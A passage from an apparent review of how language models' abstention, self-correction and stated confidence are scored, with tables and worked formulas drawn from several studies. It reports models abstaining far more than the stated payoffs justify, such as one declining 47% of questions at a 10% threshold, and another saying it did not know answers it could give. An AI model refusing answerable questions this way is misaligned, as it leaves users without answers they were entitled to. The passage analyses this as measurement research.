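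The released OLMo 3 did a little better, with 0.093. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 0.55 when t was 0.5, and at 0.68 when t was 0.9. The switching point rose by only 0.13, about a third of the required 0.4.

The score is harsh because a model that responds gradually scores low even if its switching points are correct. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the probe doesn't isolate the comparison for them. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average score rose to 0.182, and two of the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored about 0.5. These models can partly make the comparison, but they made it much less when the prompt included a real answer.

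A model may also be able to make the comparison but not use it when deciding whether to abstain. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31 on a 20-question version of the probe, yet these are the two models whose abstention rose by only about 3 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

Training did not solve the problem for OLMo 3. Moon fine-tuned the released model to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not used in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But with either version, asking for a short reply raised the share of questions answered at a threshold of 0.75 from 5% or less to about 93%.

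### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

Zong and colleagues tested a commercial model under different scoring rules. (They call it GPT-5 mini, but their appendix gives the technical name of GPT-5.5, so it is unclear which model they used.) Their prompts always gave at least 1 point for a right answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses β points and "I don't know" earns γ points, then answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being right exceeds (β + γ)/(1 + β). The table compares this threshold with the model's behavior on PopQA, using prompts without the five principles.

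| Loss for an error | Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none stated | 0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | none stated | 0.5 | 85% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 69% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 68% | 58% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.994 | 69% | 58% |
| 1 | 40 | never answer | about 43% | 72% |

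Mentioning any reward for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 cut it by only 4 more. Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had almost no effect, although the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. In the last row, the reward for abstaining was forty times the reward for a right answer, and the model still answered about 43% of the questions (calculated from the paper's other results).

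The model had less opportunity to work out the best policy than the table suggests. Zong and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and every prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it truly did not know, which is a standard for abstaining that does not depend on the payoffs.

The added abstentions fell mainly on wrong answers. Zong and colleagues take the share of wrong candidate answers that the model declined and subtract the share of right ones it declined, the same arithmetic as Cacioli's withdraw delta. With a loss of 1 for errors, adding a reward of 0.4 raised this difference from 0.21 to 0.38. The model may not have become better at recognising its errors, however. The difference is zero for a model that never abstains or always abstains, so a model that rarely abstains can raise it just by abstaining more.

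A fairer comparison holds the number of answers fixed. Zong and colleagues gave each model a plain prompt, ranked its answers by stated confidence, and kept the most confident ones, as many as the model had answered under the full I-CALM prompt. They report that I-CALM improved the difference by 28.7% on average over three models. The difference rose by 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but fell by 8% for the model they call GPT-5 mini, where ranking answers by confidence picked out errors slightly better than I-CALM did.

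### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the threshold if the model doesn't. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question and then, in a new conversation, judge whether its answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" is called P(True). P(True) is usually not calibrated, so Moon used questions with known answers to convert each value into an estimated chance that the answer was right. The program then released the answer only if that estimate was above t.

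The table compares this with the checkpoints' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. Net scores are in points per 100 questions, as in the previous section. Each figure is an average over the 12 checkpoints, so the columns don't multiply out exactly.

| Threshold | Own decisions: answered | Right | Net score | External rule: answered | Right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
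| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 5 | 46% | 71% | 18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 3 | 17% | 82% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | −5 | 4% | 89% | 1 |

The external rule responds to the threshold by construction, since raising the threshold can only remove answers. Its advantage is clear at t = 0.5, where it released many worthwhile answers that the checkpoints had declined to give. The difference at 0.75 is within the margin of error. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, P(True) was not clearly better than the checkpoints at choosing which questions to answer, so the gain at 0.5 probably comes from answering more questions.

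These results also depend on a favourable set-up, because Moon converted P(True) into probabilities using other questions from the same test. When he used TriviaQA for the conversion and PopQA for the test, the external rule at t = 0.75 released 29% of answers and scored about −26, worse than declining everything. The identity in the previous section implies that only about half of the released answers were right. The same P(True) evidently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. The conversion does not change the order of the answers, so the error lay in the position of the cut-off.

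Calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious, but it still beat the checkpoints' own decisions at 0.5 and did about as well at 0.75. A developer who wants to use such a rule therefore needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask.

### Do larger models follow the threshold?

Moon's main results come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and there is reason to expect larger models to do better. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose. On SimpleQA Verified, none of Moon's four released small models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. In three model families, the larger model responded more in Moon's supplied-probability probe. OLMo 2's response rose from 0.01 with 7 billion parameters to 0.25 with 32 billion. Ling and colleagues found that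 larger instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" less often on questions that had an answer.

Larger models are still far from exact in adjusting how often they abstain. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. He also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that leading models refused more often as penalties grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their scores. His own 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored about 33 points per 100 questions at t = 0.75, well above zero, but it declined 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and only 37% at 0.9.

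The finding that small models barely respond to the threshold may therefore not apply to the leading models. They are still worth checking, because an abstention rate that rises with the threshold can be far too high or too low, and can mask reversals on individual questions. Moon reports the question-by-question check only for small models, namely the 12 checkpoints and his fine-tuned versions of OLMo 3. His study also has only one author, covers only short factual questions, and varies the threshold mainly in one wording.

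### What to report besides the rate

An evaluator who states a threshold should ask the same questions at several thresholds and report both how many decisions reverse and how the average changes. The evaluator should also reword the prompt at least once without changing the rule, to show how much of the abstention rate depends on the wording. Moon's request for a short reply is an easy change to try.

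The evaluator also needs the model's best answer to each question it declined, to tell whether it withheld wrong answers or correct ones. These answers, which Zong and colleagues collected, also let the evaluator compare the model's choices of what to answer with a ranking by confidence at the same coverage.

Finally, the report should include its definition of an abstention. Moon's main grader, a language model, classified replies by whether they attempted an answer. A simpler program searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". At t = 0.75, without the extra line, the main grader counted 5% of the released Tulu 3's replies as abstentions and the program counted 0.2%. For one reasoning-trained version of OLMo 3, the figures were 20% and 1%. On a random sample of 240 replies, the main grader agreed with the final hand-checked labels 97% of the time and the program 84%,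 so the program's lower counts are probably less accurate.

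## How is self-correction scored, and what does it reward?

Abstention can only remove answers, but a model that reviews its answer without knowing whether it was right can change a right answer to a wrong one. A review therefore has four possible outcomes: the answer can stay right, stay wrong, change from wrong to right, or change from right to wrong.

| First answer | Right after review | Wrong after review |
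|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Broken |
| Wrong | Repaired | Still wrong |

The repair rate is the share of wrong first answers that review makes right, and the break rate is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. Either rate is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse. A model that never changes an answer has a break rate of 0%, but its repair rate is also 0%. A model that ignores its first answer and tries again, with a 50% chance of success on every question, repairs half of its errors but also breaks half of its right answers.

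### Net gain

Most studies report the net gain, which is accuracy after review minus accuracy before it. Call the first accuracy a, the repair rate r and the break rate b. The wrong first answers make up a share 1 − a of the questions, and review repairs a share r of them. The right ones make up a share a, and review breaks a share b of them. Therefore

net gain = (1 − a) × r − a × b.

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly for any set of questions. Review helps when

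r > b × a/(1 − a).

The multiplier a/(1 − a) rises steeply with accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), a single-author preprint on chains of model calls, gives values of 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% and changes more than about 5% of its right answers to wrong ones will lose accuracy even if it corrects every error.

The table compares two hypothetical models on 1,000 questions. They review their work equally well, each with a repair rate of 20% and a break rate of 3%.

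| | First accuracy 90% | First accuracy 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers | 100 | 500 |
| Repaired | 20 | 100 |
| Right first answers | 900 | 500 |
| Broken | 27 | 15 |
| Net gain | −0.7 points | +8.5 points |

Net gain rewards a model for having errors left to fix. The first model seems to be harmed by reviewing and the second seems good at it only because the second had more errors left to fix.

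The break-even accuracy for these rates is r/(r + b), or about 87%. If the rates stayed the same from round to round, repeated review would lower the first model's accuracy towards 87% and raise the second's. If review also never broke a right answer, accuracy after t rounds would be 1 − (1 − r)<sup>t</sup> × (1 − a), which approaches 100%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works out this special case. Constant rates are an optimistic assumption, because the first rounds presumably fix the easiest errors.

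### When the tester knows the answer

Some of the early enthusiasm for self-correction came from experiments in which review could not make a correct answer wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that two earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without that help on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of more than 1,200 questions each, and GPT-4 answered samples of 200. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

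| Model and test | First answer | Review with correct answers | One round without | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

All the gains disappeared, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by half on CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant. Huang and colleagues suspect that asking the model to review its answer made it more likely to choose a different one.

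Accuracy before and after review doesn't reveal what share of its wrong answers a model repairs or what share of its right answers it breaks. Reitich shows this with GPT-4's first round of review on GSM8K, where right answers fell from 191 out of 200 to 183. GPT-4 must have broken eight more answers than it repaired. Since it started with only nine wrong answers, it repaired between zero and nine of them and broke between 8 and 17 right ones. Its repair rate could therefore have been anything from 0% to 100%.

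Huang and colleagues identified two more ways that studies can overstate the benefit of self-correction. The first is starting from a poor prompt. On a constrained writing task, an earlier study had reported that review raised the score from 44% to 67%, but a better initial prompt scored 81.8% without review, and review then lowered the score to 75.1%. The second is ignoring how many model calls review uses. One round took three calls, and a majority vote over three independent answers, which takes the same number, raised a version of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 82.5% on GSM8K.

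Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and reached a similar view. They found no reliable evidence that models could improve their best first answers on general tasks just by prompting themselves for feedback. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after fine-tuning on a large amount of data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check separately. They concluded that the main obstacle was producing the feedback, which requires finding what is wrong with an answer.

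### Answers that are easy to check

Newer models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on three sets of problems. SAT asks for true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires putting them into the formula. The other two were BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test.

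Stav and colleagues report all four outcomes, so we can calculate both rates. Each cell below gives the repair rate and the break rate in per cent, then the net gain in points.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 / +30.3 | 15 / 24 / +8.6 | 12 / 35 / −1.3 | 10 / 63 / +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 / +18.0 | 14 / 24 / +3.2 | 20 / 38 / −0.5 | 12 / 77 / +2.5 |
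| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / 1 / +14.1 | 22 / 7 / +11.7 | 11 / 8 / +3.8 | 17 / 63 / +6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / 1 / +22.2 | 24 / 25 / +5.2 | 27 / 23 / +5.8 | 19 / 52 / +7.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 100 / 0 / +3.0 | 9 / 0 / +1.4 | 25 / 3 / +1.1 | 16 / 27 / +1.2 |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro elsewhere.)

On SAT, Mistral Large had the highest net gain of the five models and Gemini Pro had the lowest, even though Gemini Pro repaired all of its errors and broke no correct answers. Mistral had the lowest repair rate and the highest break rate. It gained more because its initial accuracy was 35%, compared with Gemini Pro's 97%, so it had many more errors to repair.

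The HLE results are odder. Four of the five models broke more than half of their right answers and still gained, because they had so few right answers to break. Claude Haiku 4.5 started at 11%. Its second answer was right 12% of the time when the first had been wrong, and 23% of the time when the first had been right. The two figures would be equal for a model that ignored its first answer completely, so Haiku was not far from guessing afresh. (Its gain and Mistral's were not statistically significant.)

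The SAT results look much more like real correction, since review fixed at least half of each model's errors and changed few right answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can check a solution. They had two language models rate how easy the BBEH tasks were to check, and the average gain was larger on tasks rated easier, with a correlation of 0.65. This agrees with Kamoi and colleagues about the bottleneck. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare review with voting among several answers, so some of these gains may be smaller than voting could achieve with the same number of calls.

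In their Codenames game, where a player gives one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns when asked to review it, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Accuracy alone would not explain this failure, which is close to Cacioli's concept of control without monitoring.

### Do weaker models correct more of their own errors?

In the single-author preprint *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tries to separate failing to notice an error from failing to fix it. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li then gave each model its own wrong solutions and asked it, in separate tests, to judge whether the solution was correct, find the first mistake, and write a corrected solution.

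| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected on request | Corrected with a hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

The hint was the model's own guess about where it had gone wrong. Li concludes that hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8.

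Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its errors but corrected 29%, so it must have fixed many of them by solving the problem again without first judging the old solution wrong. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%. GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate may partly reflect a tendency to call solutions wrong. The correction tests also left out right solutions, so the break rate and net gain can't be calculated.

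Li's main finding, which he calls the Accuracy-Correction Paradox, is that the most accurate model, DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors. The evidence from a single correction request is weak, because DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors and would have matched GPT-3.5's rate by correcting three more. After three rounds, DeepSeek had corrected 20% of its errors and the other models 68% and 61%, a gap far too large to be chance. DeepSeek's remaining errors seem to have been harder for it to fix.

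To explain this, Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem rather than slipping in arithmetic. He had each model classify its own errors, and 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. These labels are weak evidence, partly because even Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to notice 90% of its errors, had to classify them. DeepSeek's labels apparently cover only some of its 30 errors, since no whole number out of 30 gives the 44% reported for its largest category. Also, 63% of Claude's errors were of the deep kinds, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's, yet Claude corrected slightly more on request.

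The difference might come from the questions instead. DeepSeek solved 94% of the problems, so its errors are concentrated on whatever was hardest in the set. GPT-3.5 also failed many easier problems, which it could often solve on another try. Suppose that both models repair 40% of their errors on easier problems and 10% on harder ones:

| | Errors on easier problems | Errors on harder problems | Repaired | Repair rate |
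|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 68 | about 47 | 28% |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 24 | about 5 | 16% |

These invented figures nearly reproduce Li's results on a single request, using two models that are equally good at reviewing any given problem. Reitich found a real example of the effect in arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nested operations. Repair and break rates pooled across all the problems could give a wrong prediction of a review's result when the mix of levels changed.

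A fairer comparison would use only the problems that both models got wrong. If DeepSeek still repaired fewer, its errors would be deeper in Li's sense. If both models repaired a similar share, the mix of problems would explain most of the paradox. Li gave every model the same 500 problems, so his data could support this comparison, though at most 30 problems would qualify. With so few errors, mistakes in the answer key would also matter, since a model can't repair an answer that was right all along.

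Stav and colleagues' data show no general relationship between a model's first accuracy and the share of its errors it repairs. Mistral Large had the lowest first accuracy on all four tests in the earlier table, and Gemini Pro had the highest. Mistral repaired a larger share of its errors than Gemini did on the open-ended BBEH questions, but a smaller share on the other three tests.

### Unreadable answers that look like corrections

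All these scores depend on extracting the final answer from a model's reply. A reply may hit the length limit before it reaches the answer, or the model may copy a placeholder from the instructions without filling it in. The grading program then finds no answer and marks the reply wrong. If the second attempt gives the correct answer, the program records a repair, even though the model may not have revised anything.

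Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much this matters. They split the net gain into three parts:

net gain = content change + answers recovered − answers lost.

The content change is repairs minus breaks as a share of all questions, where repairs and breaks are counted only if the program could read both answers. Recovered answers were unreadable at first and right after review, while lost answers were right at first and unreadable after review. The preprint covers 29 combinations of model, test and prompt, with 164 to 400 questions in each. It uses four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 with 12 billion. The table shows a selection of the results in percentage points.

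| Model and test | Net gain | Content change | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, ARC | −2.3 | −5.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and ARC is a multiple-choice test of school science. Almost all of the 9B model's 14.5-point gain on MMLU, which would normally be taken as impressive self-correction, came from the 20% of first answers that the program could not read.

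Prompt wording could even reverse the result. Chen and colleagues' first prompts often led to unfinished replies, so they rewrote the prompts and allowed longer replies. On GSM8K, the 4B model's net gain went from −6.8 points to +1.0, while the content change was −0.3 both times. They say the same pattern holds for all eight combinations they ran under both sets of prompts, but it doesn't hold for the smallest model on ARC, where the content change went from +4.4 points to −4.7 and the effect of unreadable answers moved in the opposite direction.

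When a first reply is unreadable, nobody knows what the model would have answered, so its later answer could still be a real change. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of finding out. First, they added "Therefore, my final answer is" to the original reply and let the model continue for a few words. For the 4B model on GSM8K, under the old prompts, this produced the right answer on 63.5% of the unreadable replies. The full review produced the right answer on only 19.2% of the same questions, so the model mostly needed a chance to finish its first reply.

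The second check kept the text of both replies but forced the model to end each with an option letter or a number. If unreadable answers explained the whole effect, the net gain should have shrunk to the content change. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the gain moved a median of 71% of the way there. (Chen and colleagues' text counts eight such combinations, but their table has six.) The 9B model's gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points, and the 4B model's from 10.5 to 4.8. Some of what remains may be genuine correction, but forcing an answer also gives the model another chance to think of one, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

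When the program could read both answers, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters changed under 1% of them on most tests, with TriviaQA as the main exception. The 0.8B and 2B models changed between 4% and 20%, and in five of six tests they turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The larger models therefore had a low break rate mostly because they rarely changed their answers.

Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The content change was exactly zero in all five tests, although net gains ranged from 8.0 to 27.5 points. But only 51% of questions in Hy3's MMLU run had two readable answers, and four of the five tests exceeded the main experiment's limit on unreadable answers. These results are better evidence of how badly the measurement can go wrong than of how large models review their work.

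The study has other weaknesses, as Chen and colleagues introduced that limit after seeing early results and ran the Qwen and Gemma models with their reasoning modes off. It also doesn't show that earlier findings were due to unreadable answers, since Huang and colleagues had added instructions about answer format to make grading more precise. But the four outcomes that Stav and colleagues report cannot show how many of their repairs were to unreadable answers, and neither can any study that publishes only accuracy before and after review.

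### Reviewing only doubtful answers

If reviewing everything breaks too many right answers, a model could review only those in which it has low confidence. Suppose that a confidence measure sends a share w of the wrong answers to review and a share v of the right ones. Then

net gain = (1 − a) × w × r − a × v × b,

where r and b are now the repair and break rates among the reviewed answers. The model from the earlier example, with a first accuracy of 90%, lost 0.7 points by reviewing everything. If it reviewed 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and r and b stayed at 20% and 3%, it would gain about 0.7 points. Even perfect selection would gain only 2 points, because that is all the review can repair.

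Chen and colleagues calculated how good a confidence measure must be for selective review to gain at least one point. They call this minimum the calibration floor, a slightly misleading name because the minimum concerns discrimination, not calibration. They compared this floor with the best of five measures, including stated confidence and token probability, using only questions with two readable answers.

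The two smallest models failed in all six of their tests. They made errors that review could fix, but none of the measures separated right answers from wrong ones well enough. The larger models' confidence was often informative, but they changed so few answers that a perfect choice between the first and revised answers would have added little. Across their 19 tests, it would have scored at most 3.6 points higher than always revising or never revising, whichever was better, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

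Only the 9B model's results on TriviaQA looked promising. Chen and colleagues had chosen one confidence measure for their main test in advance, set its cut-off on half the questions and held out the other half. On the held-out half, selective review beat the better simple policy by 0.5 points, but it was not clearly better than reviewing the same number of answers at random.

They also tried an existing method that tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and to update it otherwise. Its inventors had reported that it raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 74.9% to 77.1%. In the new test, Qwen3.5 4B stayed at about 82%, and the 9B version fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. OpenAI has withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 used in the original study, so nobody can repeat that experiment exactly.

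### The same mistake from the user

In the studies described so far, each model reviewed its own errors, which makes comparison difficult because no two models make the same ones. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives every model the same errors. In one condition, the user's message contains a mistake, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, Tsui writes the same mistake into the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. The test has 2,047 items, ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics problems.

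The score, which Tsui calls the blind spot, is

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply)/(accuracy after the same error from the user).

If a model corrects 80% of errors made by users but only 20% of the same errors when they are presented as its own, its blind spot is 75%, because the second rate is 75% lower than the first. The average blind spot across 14 open models without a reasoning mode was 64.5%. These models could often correct a mistake when a user made it, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they failed to correct it in their own reply.

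Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Fine-tuning on examples that contain corrections also reduced it. Tsui takes this as evidence that the polished answers in ordinary training examples teach models to carry on after a mistake.

The design avoids the problem that stronger models' remaining errors are harder, but the planted errors may be unlike a model's own. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch, and says the 64.5% does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in normal use.

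The comparison also changes where the mistake appears in the conversation, as well as who made it. A user's message calls for a new reply, while a mistake at the end of the model's reply can look like a finished answer. Tsui therefore limits his claim to the effect of position in the conversation. The score is a ratio, and it is defined as zero for a model that corrects neither its own errors nor the user's. Since the formula includes only wrong answers, it also can't penalise a model that would "correct" right ones.

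### Models that revise before they answer

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often correct themselves along the way. Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of planted errors with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. With the mode off, adding "Wait" raised recovery to 86.8%.

A test that asks for a second look after the answer misses all the corrections made before it. Suppose a model's first draft, inside its reasoning, would be right on 80% of questions. While reasoning, it repairs half of its errors and breaks 1% of its right answers:

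80 + 10 − 0.8 = 89.2%.

The evaluator sees only the 89.2% and records it as first accuracy. The remaining errors have already survived one review, so a second will probably repair fewer of them. At a repair rate of 10% and a break rate of 1%, the measured gain from self-correction is only about 0.2 points, even though the first review added 9.2.

Stav and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason for Gemini Pro's small gains. It can't fully explain them, since the model still corrected all of its SAT errors on a second look. A small gain also doesn't show that a model has been correcting itself out of sight. Even with their reasoning modes off, Chen and colleagues' larger Qwen and Gemma models hardly changed any answers.

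To count the corrections hidden in a model's reasoning, an evaluator would need access to the full reasoning and a rule for telling draft answers from passing ideas. The evaluator would then score each change of answer as fixing an error or introducing one. Comparing the same model with its reasoning mode on and off is easier, but the difference in accuracy would overstate how much the model corrects itself, because reasoning also helps it get problems right the first time.

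## How is calibrated confidence scored, and what does it reward?

When a model states its confidence, it attaches a number to its answer without changing the answer. Every score in this section compares these numbers with whether the answers were correct, over many answers.

### Calibration error

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and states a confidence of 90%, 70% or 50% each time.

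| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 15 points |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 points.

Zero is the best score. Real models use more than three confidence values, so evaluators usually sort the answers by confidence into bins, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right.

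Another model might also get 60 of the 100 right but report 60% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence doesn't help a user find the 40 wrong answers. The graded model is more useful for this purpose despite its worse ECE, because 70% of the answers it marks at 50% are wrong. ECE doesn't capture this advantage because it measures only calibration, and separating right answers from wrong ones is a matter of discrimination.

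ECE also depends on how answers are binned, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. If a model says 80% for answers that are right 40% of the time, and 40% for equally many answers that are right 80% of the time, a single bin containing both groups would show no error. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, scored GPT-5.2's confidence on MMLU questions with ten bins of equal width and got an ECE of 8.2 points. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, the same replies gave an ECE of 5.1 points.

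### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score does not use bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between that value and the stated probability, and averages the squares over all answers. A right answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so lower is better. The graded model scores 0.226 and the model that always says 60% scores 0.24, so the graded model does better here, though it does worse under ECE.

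A standard identity shows why:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + difficulty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and the share right, 0.021 for the graded model. Resolution is the average squared distance between the share right at each confidence level and the share right overall. For the graded model it is

0.4 × (0.80 − 0.60)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0.60)² + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.60)² = 0.035.

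Difficulty is the overall share of answers that are right times the overall share that are wrong, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. The graded model loses 0.021 through poor calibration but gains 0.035 by sorting its answers into better and worse groups, while the other model loses and gains nothing.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty for the model being scored. It is largest when the model gets half the questions right and falls to zero when it gets them all right, so a more accurate model tends to have a better Brier score even if it is no better at monitoring its answers.

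### The type-2 curve

To measure discrimination alone, researchers use methods from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions made from noisy evidence. Answering the question is the type-1 task, and judging one's own answer is the type-2 task. In the usual procedure, described in *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), the evaluator picks a cut-off and counts any confidence at or above it as high. The hit rate is the share of right answers given with high confidence, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence.

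With a cut-off of 90%, the graded model has a hit rate of 53% (32 of 60) and a false-alarm rate of 20% (8 of 40). With a cut-off of 70%, the rates are 90% and 65%. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counted as half. The graded model's area is 0.71. A model whose confidence is always 60% has an area of 0.5, which is the chance level, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

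The area depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so it stays the same if a model lowers every confidence by 20 points. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) uses an extreme case to separate discrimination from calibration. Someone who says 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one has an area of 1 and terrible calibration. A program could use those numbers perfectly by rejecting anything below 100%, but a person who read "99%" would trust answers that are always wrong.

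### When the model only says "yes, I know"

Some tests ask the model only for a yes or no on whether it knows the answer. The obvious score is agreement, the share of questions on which the model says "yes" and answers correctly or says "no" and answers incorrectly. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and says "yes" to all of them scores 90%, even though its replies don't distinguish the questions it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.

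Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) encountered this when testing three commercial models on TriviaQA in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked each question directly and, in a separate conversation, asked whether the model knew the answer. The two "yes" columns below are derived from their published figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
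|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 88.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 95.3% | 76.8% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 52.5% | 0.95 |

Gemini has the highest agreement, but it would have scored two points higher by saying "yes" to everything. Claude has the lowest agreement because it said "no" to many questions it could answer. It also said "no" to almost half the questions it got wrong, while Gemini did so for fewer than one in eight.

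The last column gives type-2 d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the standardised hit rate minus the standardised false-alarm rate:

type-2 d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0 and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. For Gemini, z(97.0%) is 1.88 and z(88.4%) is 1.20, so type-2 d′, the difference, is 0.68. A model scores zero if it outputs "yes" equally often for right and wrong answers.

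Park and colleagues present type-2 d′ as unaffected by a model's general tendency to say "yes", an assumption Fleming and Lau had warned against. The formula would remove that tendency if confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, but the two distributions generally don't have that form.

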